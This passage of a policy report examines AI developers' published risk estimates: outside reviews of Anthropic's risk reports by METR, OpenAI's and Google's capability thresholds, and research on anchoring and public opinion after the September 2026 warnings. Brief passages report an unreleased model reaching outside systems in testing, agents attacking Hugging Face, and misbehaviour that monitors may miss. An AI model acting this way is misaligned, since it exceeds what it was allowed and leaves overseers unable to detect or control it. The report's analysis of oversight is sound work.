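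The outside reviewer, METR, disagreed on this point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. The disagreement matters because an early warning is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

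METR's own measurement shows how uncertain the figure is. By October, one composite of test scores was rising at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

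The public can't check much of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic didn't want to give other developers information that might speed up their work. That is a reasonable concern, but readers have to take the conclusions on trust, much as they would a bare probability estimate.

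### Who reviews the reviewer

The terms of these reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. One of its conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess.

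Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this falls far short of a proper audit. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared centre with some of them. Gyges thinks financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

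METR's published criticisms are evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. It called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and disputed the August threshold, which is much more than QinetiQ did for the Nimrod. The stronger objection is that METR lacks authority. It can criticise a safety argument after Anthropic has acted on it, but the HSE can stop a platform from operating until it is satisfied. Better access would make METR's criticism better informed but wouldn't give it a regulator's powers. Mowshowitz reported that a trust that helps to oversee Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the August document but had not done so.

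### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's published assessments centre on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The level doesn't express how likely an attack is, but an outsider with access could test whether the model has this ability, whereas nobody could test a percentage in that way.

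OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another of its models. This result compares the two models but doesn't estimate harm. Astra may have received fewer flags because it behaved better or because its bad behaviour was harder to detect, so a reviewer would want to know how often the monitor misses deliberate test cases.

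Under the rules OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the main review is internal. OpenAI says a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, its leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting those rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

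OpenAI's new approach, announced in November, includes safety cases. Staff must make an evidence-based argument, and a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. This timing is sensible because that summer's incidents happened during research and testing, before customers had the models. Whether the cases resemble the offshore ones or the Nimrod's will depend largely on whether reviewers can refuse a launch that OpenAI's leaders want.

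Google likewise reports risk mainly through capabilities. Its safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and its model reports state whether tests suggest that a model has reached one. Readers get a category for each kind of danger but no probability of catastrophe.

METR has assessed all three companies, along with Meta, in a pilot that began in February 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. METR wrote the assessment itself instead of reviewing each company's argument. It said the companies had withheld nothing from readers that was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked. Having METR write the assessment avoids the main weakness of a self-written safety case, which is that the company chooses the questions.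 But the assessor still depends on the company for access, and may not know enough about its systems to ask the right questions.

### The argument or the number

A regulator probably learns more from a developer's argument than from its headline estimate. METR's review in May is the best evidence from AI, because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate. The faults it identified gave Anthropic something to fix, which the conclusion did not. For the 737 MAX, the most useful fact was Boeing's assumption about pilots, which a regulator could have tested in a simulator.

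The advantage disappears if nobody reads the argument critically. Anthropic's August document is 186 pages long, and a company could hide a weak claim in a much longer one. Review also takes time. METR published its findings on automated research in November, almost four months after Anthropic assessed its models. A developer that builds a new model every few months could always be ahead of its reviewers, unless it had to wait for them as an offshore operator does.

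Numbers can also make an argument easier to attack. In the invented example, the developer had to multiply three figures to reach 1 in 8,000, which gave the reviewer reason to ask about independence. If the developer had written that each safeguard was "strong" and the overall risk "low", it could have made the same mistake without revealing it. A regulator could therefore ask for ranges on the testable claims and the method for combining them, and treat the final figure as a check on the reasoning rather than the main result.

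Even an excellent safety case covers only one system and one use, and small risks from many systems add up. Most developers' public estimates are about the whole industry, but nobody is responsible for writing a safety case for the whole industry.

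## How published estimates affect public opinion

A single percentage can reach millions of people in a day, while few will read a 186-page risk report. Supporters of publication hope a published estimate would help voters judge the danger. It could also pull their judgement towards a number that deserves little weight, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

### The wheel experiment

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, which they rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Offering money for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

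Psychologists often measure anchoring by dividing the gap between the answers by the gap between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 36%.

People who ignored the wheel would have scored 0%, and people who simply repeated its number would have scored 100%.

Anchoring is one of the most reliable effects in psychology. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and found larger effects than the original research had. But when David Shanks and colleagues (2020) tested numbers that people just happened to see, such as one in a restaurant's name, they found no convincing effect. A published estimate is therefore most likely to act as an anchor when people consider whether the true risk is higher or lower.

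### When people distrust the source

Readers can question a developer's motives, but experiments suggest that suspicion only partly protects them from being influenced by its estimate. Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein (1996) gave students the same injury lawsuit but varied how much compensation the plaintiff demanded. The average award was about $1,000 when she asked for $100, $36,000 when she asked for $20,000, and $440,000 when she asked for $5 million. When she asked for $1 billion, the students thought her more selfish but still awarded about $490,000 on average.

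Professionals also anchor on numbers from people with a stake in the outcome. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents value a real house and varied the asking price in its information pack. Agents know that sellers want a high price, but by Kahneman's later calculation, their valuations still moved by 41% of the gap between the high and low asking prices, compared with 48% for students with no experience of the business. The agents denied that the asking price had influenced them.

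Warnings don't solve the problem either. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1996) told some people about anchoring and asked them to resist it, but their answers still moved towards the anchor. A regulator that printed "this estimate may be unreliable" beside a developer's 10% could not count on readers to discount the figure properly.

### Anchoring and learning

A reader whose estimate changes after hearing a developer's isn't necessarily making a mistake. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, whereas Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has seen research that the public hasn't. Suppose a reader starts with an estimate of 2%, hears 10%, and gives the new figure a weight w:

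new estimate = 2% + w × (10% − 2%).

If w is 36%, as in the wheel experiment, the reader's estimate ends up at 4.9%. That could be too much or too little, depending on how well informed and honest the speaker is.

Researchers can distinguish anchoring from learning by varying the source of an estimate. If readers shift their own estimates as much toward a random number as toward an expert's, they are anchoring. If they shift more toward the estimate of someone with better evidence, at least the extra shift reflects learning. Readers should also count each piece of evidence only once, even if they see the same post quoted ten times.

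Learning from a published estimate can move a reader's own estimate away from it. Suppose an official puts a risk at 2% and expects a cautious company to report 0.2%. If the company reports 1%, the official has reason to raise their own estimate above 2%, because the reported figure is five times what they expected. Anchoring would instead pull the official's estimate down towards 1%.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

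People find very small probabilities especially hard to judge. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to give the risk of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When people answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference.

Neither answer is a reliable measure of what the public believes. On a percentage scale, 1% can feel like the smallest available answer, although it is a very high chance of extinction. The examples of rare events may have anchored the second group and pulled its answers down. Regulators should therefore ask every developer for estimates in the same format, or they could mistake a difference in format for a difference of opinion.

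The format of an estimate also affects how people react to it. In 2000 Paul Slovic and colleagues asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient who might become violent. When the risk was given as a percentage, 21% refused. When the same risk was given as a number of patients out of 100, 41% refused, probably because they pictured the violent ones. A regulator could change the public's reaction to an estimate by publishing "10 in 100" instead of "10%".

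### Experiments on AI warnings

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic threat, others described present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others described benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern overall.

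This weakens one objection to publishing developers' estimates. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but didn't test different probabilities or speakers, so their experiments don't show what effect including a probability would have. They also measured reactions soon after reading, when a headline is likely to have its greatest effect.

Older research suggests that an estimate's effect may depend on who gives it. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had people read arguments about the powers of the courts. A criminal persuaded hardly anyone when arguing for weaker courts, but was very persuasive when arguing for stronger ones. A developer's high estimate could likewise gain credibility because it seems to go against the developer's interests, but only with readers who don't see it as advertising.

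Readers seem to tolerate stated uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range around a fact, such as an unemployment figure, reduced trust in the figure only slightly, while vague verbal warnings that it was uncertain reduced trust more. If this holds for forecasts, a developer could publish "between 1% and 20%" without losing much credibility, and readers would have a less precise number to anchor on.

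A pollster could test these effects by randomly dividing people into three groups. One group would read that AI might cause extinction, another that a developer puts the chance at 10%, and the third that an independent forecaster puts it at 10%. About 1,600 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points in the share who are worried.

### The September 2026 warnings

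A developer's estimate became public unplanned on 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios, he also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives softened their language for the press. Hubinger publicly agreed, estimated the chance at more than 10% within ten years, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

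Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios. It warned of extinction but gave no probability. The percentage came from Hubinger's reply and spread through headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Most people probably saw Hubinger's estimate together with a resignation, an accusation and a frightening description, so the episode is a poor test of how an estimate alone affects public opinion.

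The headlines also separated the number from its context. Maxwell (2026) explained in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, but the headline left out both that distinction and the qualifier "more than". A regulator publishing an estimate would face the same problem, however carefully it defined the event.

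Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as a blunder or "fear marketing", but others took it as a safety warning. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of catastrophe. In a Politico poll a few days later, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

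The response in Congress was quick but limited. Senator Bernie Sanders called on senators to meet, as Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reported, and planned a briefing for the following week. He also promised a bill to ban superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban the week before, so the posts publicized an existing idea. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing on 16 September.

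Common Dreams reported one critic's complaint that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. The bipartisan transparency bill followed on 24 September, 16 days after the warnings. The warnings may have helped the bill's sponsors, but the sponsors could easily have been preparing it already.

### Polls before and after

Several pollsters asked Americans about extinction or similar outcomes before and after the posts. The earlier results appear in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a YouGov survey (2026), and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The later results come from the Politico poll and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

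| Date of poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| May–June 2026 | Likely that AI will cause human extinction (registered voters) | 27% |
| **8 September 2026** | **Coxon and Hubinger post their warnings** | |
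| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the apparent rise in fear of extinction over the summer, from 27% to 63%, could come from the polls' wording. The 63% in the September poll combines the 17% who called AI's destruction of humanity "almost certain", the 20% who called the risk significant and the 26% who called it moderate. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate could reasonably tell one pollster that extinction is unlikely and another that the risk is at least moderate.

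The two polls with matching questions came before the posts. Concern rose from 36% to 45% in 16 months, or a little over half a point a month. If that trend had continued, concern would have reached about 48% by mid-September without any warning from Anthropic. A pollster would need a figure well above 48% to find an effect, because the spring survey alone had a margin of error of 3.8 points.

Quinnipiac repeated one question, which asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% thought it would, little changed from March. This suggests that the warnings did not turn many people against AI in general. But people can fear extinction and still find a chatbot useful, so the answers can't show whether their fear of extinction changed.

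It would be hard to isolate the posts' effect on public opinion even with a perfectly matched pair of polls, because other events could also have affected opinion. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's chief scientist had called for "extreme caution" just before Coxon resigned, as Maxwell reported. Concern had also been growing for years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

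Concern grew unevenly across political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome had risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If people anchored on developers' numbers regardless of politics, concern should have changed more similarly in the two groups. But the groups may have followed different news or trusted different people.

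It isn't clear that a published estimate of 10% would frighten people. Many who already think AI will probably destroy humanity put the chance above 10%, so anchoring on the published number would reassure them, while it would alarm people who had never considered the danger. An average could hide both changes because they go in opposite directions. Survey answers may also exaggerate people's confidence. In an earlier YouGov survey, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion.

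Fear of AI doesn't always make it a political priority. Jain reports that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues in early summer, although 27% thought it likely to cause extinction. This casts doubt on Max Tegmark's hope that published estimates would create the political will for safety rules. In a Quinnipiac University poll taken after the warnings, 86% of people supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. But YouGov had found 75% in favour of more regulation in the spring, so support for rules was already high before Hubinger gave his estimate.

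CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans mostly wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). These answers don't look like panic, which is some reassurance for a regulator considering whether to publish developers' estimates.

### Chemical plants' worst cases

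American chemical plants offer a precedent for telling the public about possible disasters. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require accident plans from plants that held large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals. Each plant had to describe a worst case, in which its most dangerous tank or pipe failed in weather that kept the gas concentrated. It had to estimate how far the gas could travel and how many people lived within that distance. About 15,000 plants filed plans, starting in 1999.

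The worst-case scenarios gave the size of a disaster but not its probability, which made them easy to misread. EPA data showed that at 123 plants, more than a million people lived within the danger zone. A single accident could harm only some of them, because the zone was a full circle and the wind would carry the gas over only part of it. These plants were also not necessarily the most likely to have an accident.

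Congress restricted access to the scenarios in August 1999, after the FBI and the chemical industry warned that an online database would help terrorists choose targets. The law temporarily exempted the scenarios from freedom of information requests and ordered the government to weigh the risks and benefits of releasing them. Under rules issued in 2000, people could read paper copies in government reading rooms and take notes, but not make photocopies. Most people could read about no more than ten plants a month. Congress also required plants to explain their scenarios to local people, usually at a public meeting.

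Congress was worried about helping attackers, not about alarming people who lived nearby. A 10% chance of catastrophe, published without supporting details, would not help an attacker, so this precedent is no reason to keep the number secret. It is a better reason to restrict the details behind the number, such as which biological questions get past a model's safeguards. Unfortunately, outsiders often need those details to judge whether the estimate is any good. The public meetings suggest a partial solution, since a developer could explain its reasoning to the people at risk without publishing instructions for causing harm.

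### Regulators and rival companies

Officials who read developers' estimates would be vulnerable to anchoring too. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) gave American federal magistrate judges a serious injury case. Some first had to rule on a baseless claim that the damages fell below $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who never saw the claim. The $75,000 figure was unrelated to the injury, but it seems to have reduced the average award by 29%.

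For an AI regulator, a low anchor is probably a greater danger than a high one. An official who knows that companies have reason to understate the risk may still not correct for it enough. The official could write down an independent estimate, with reasons, before opening the company's file. Listing reasons why the company's figure might be wrong would also help. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues found that this reduced anchoring among car experts estimating a used car's value.

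Companies could also anchor on one another's estimates. In an experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), 144 students answered factual questions several times. When they could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. If AI companies publish one after another, their estimates might also converge, and the agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

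Suppose one of the firms at 2% publishes first in the earlier five-firm example, where the private estimates are 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 25%. If each of the others then moves its estimate 36% of the way towards 2%, the firm at 25% reports 16.7% and the average falls from 7% to 5.2%. The most worried firm, which may know something the others don't, changes its answer most. A regulator could avoid this by collecting every estimate before publishing any, though firms could still anchor on one another's answers the following year.
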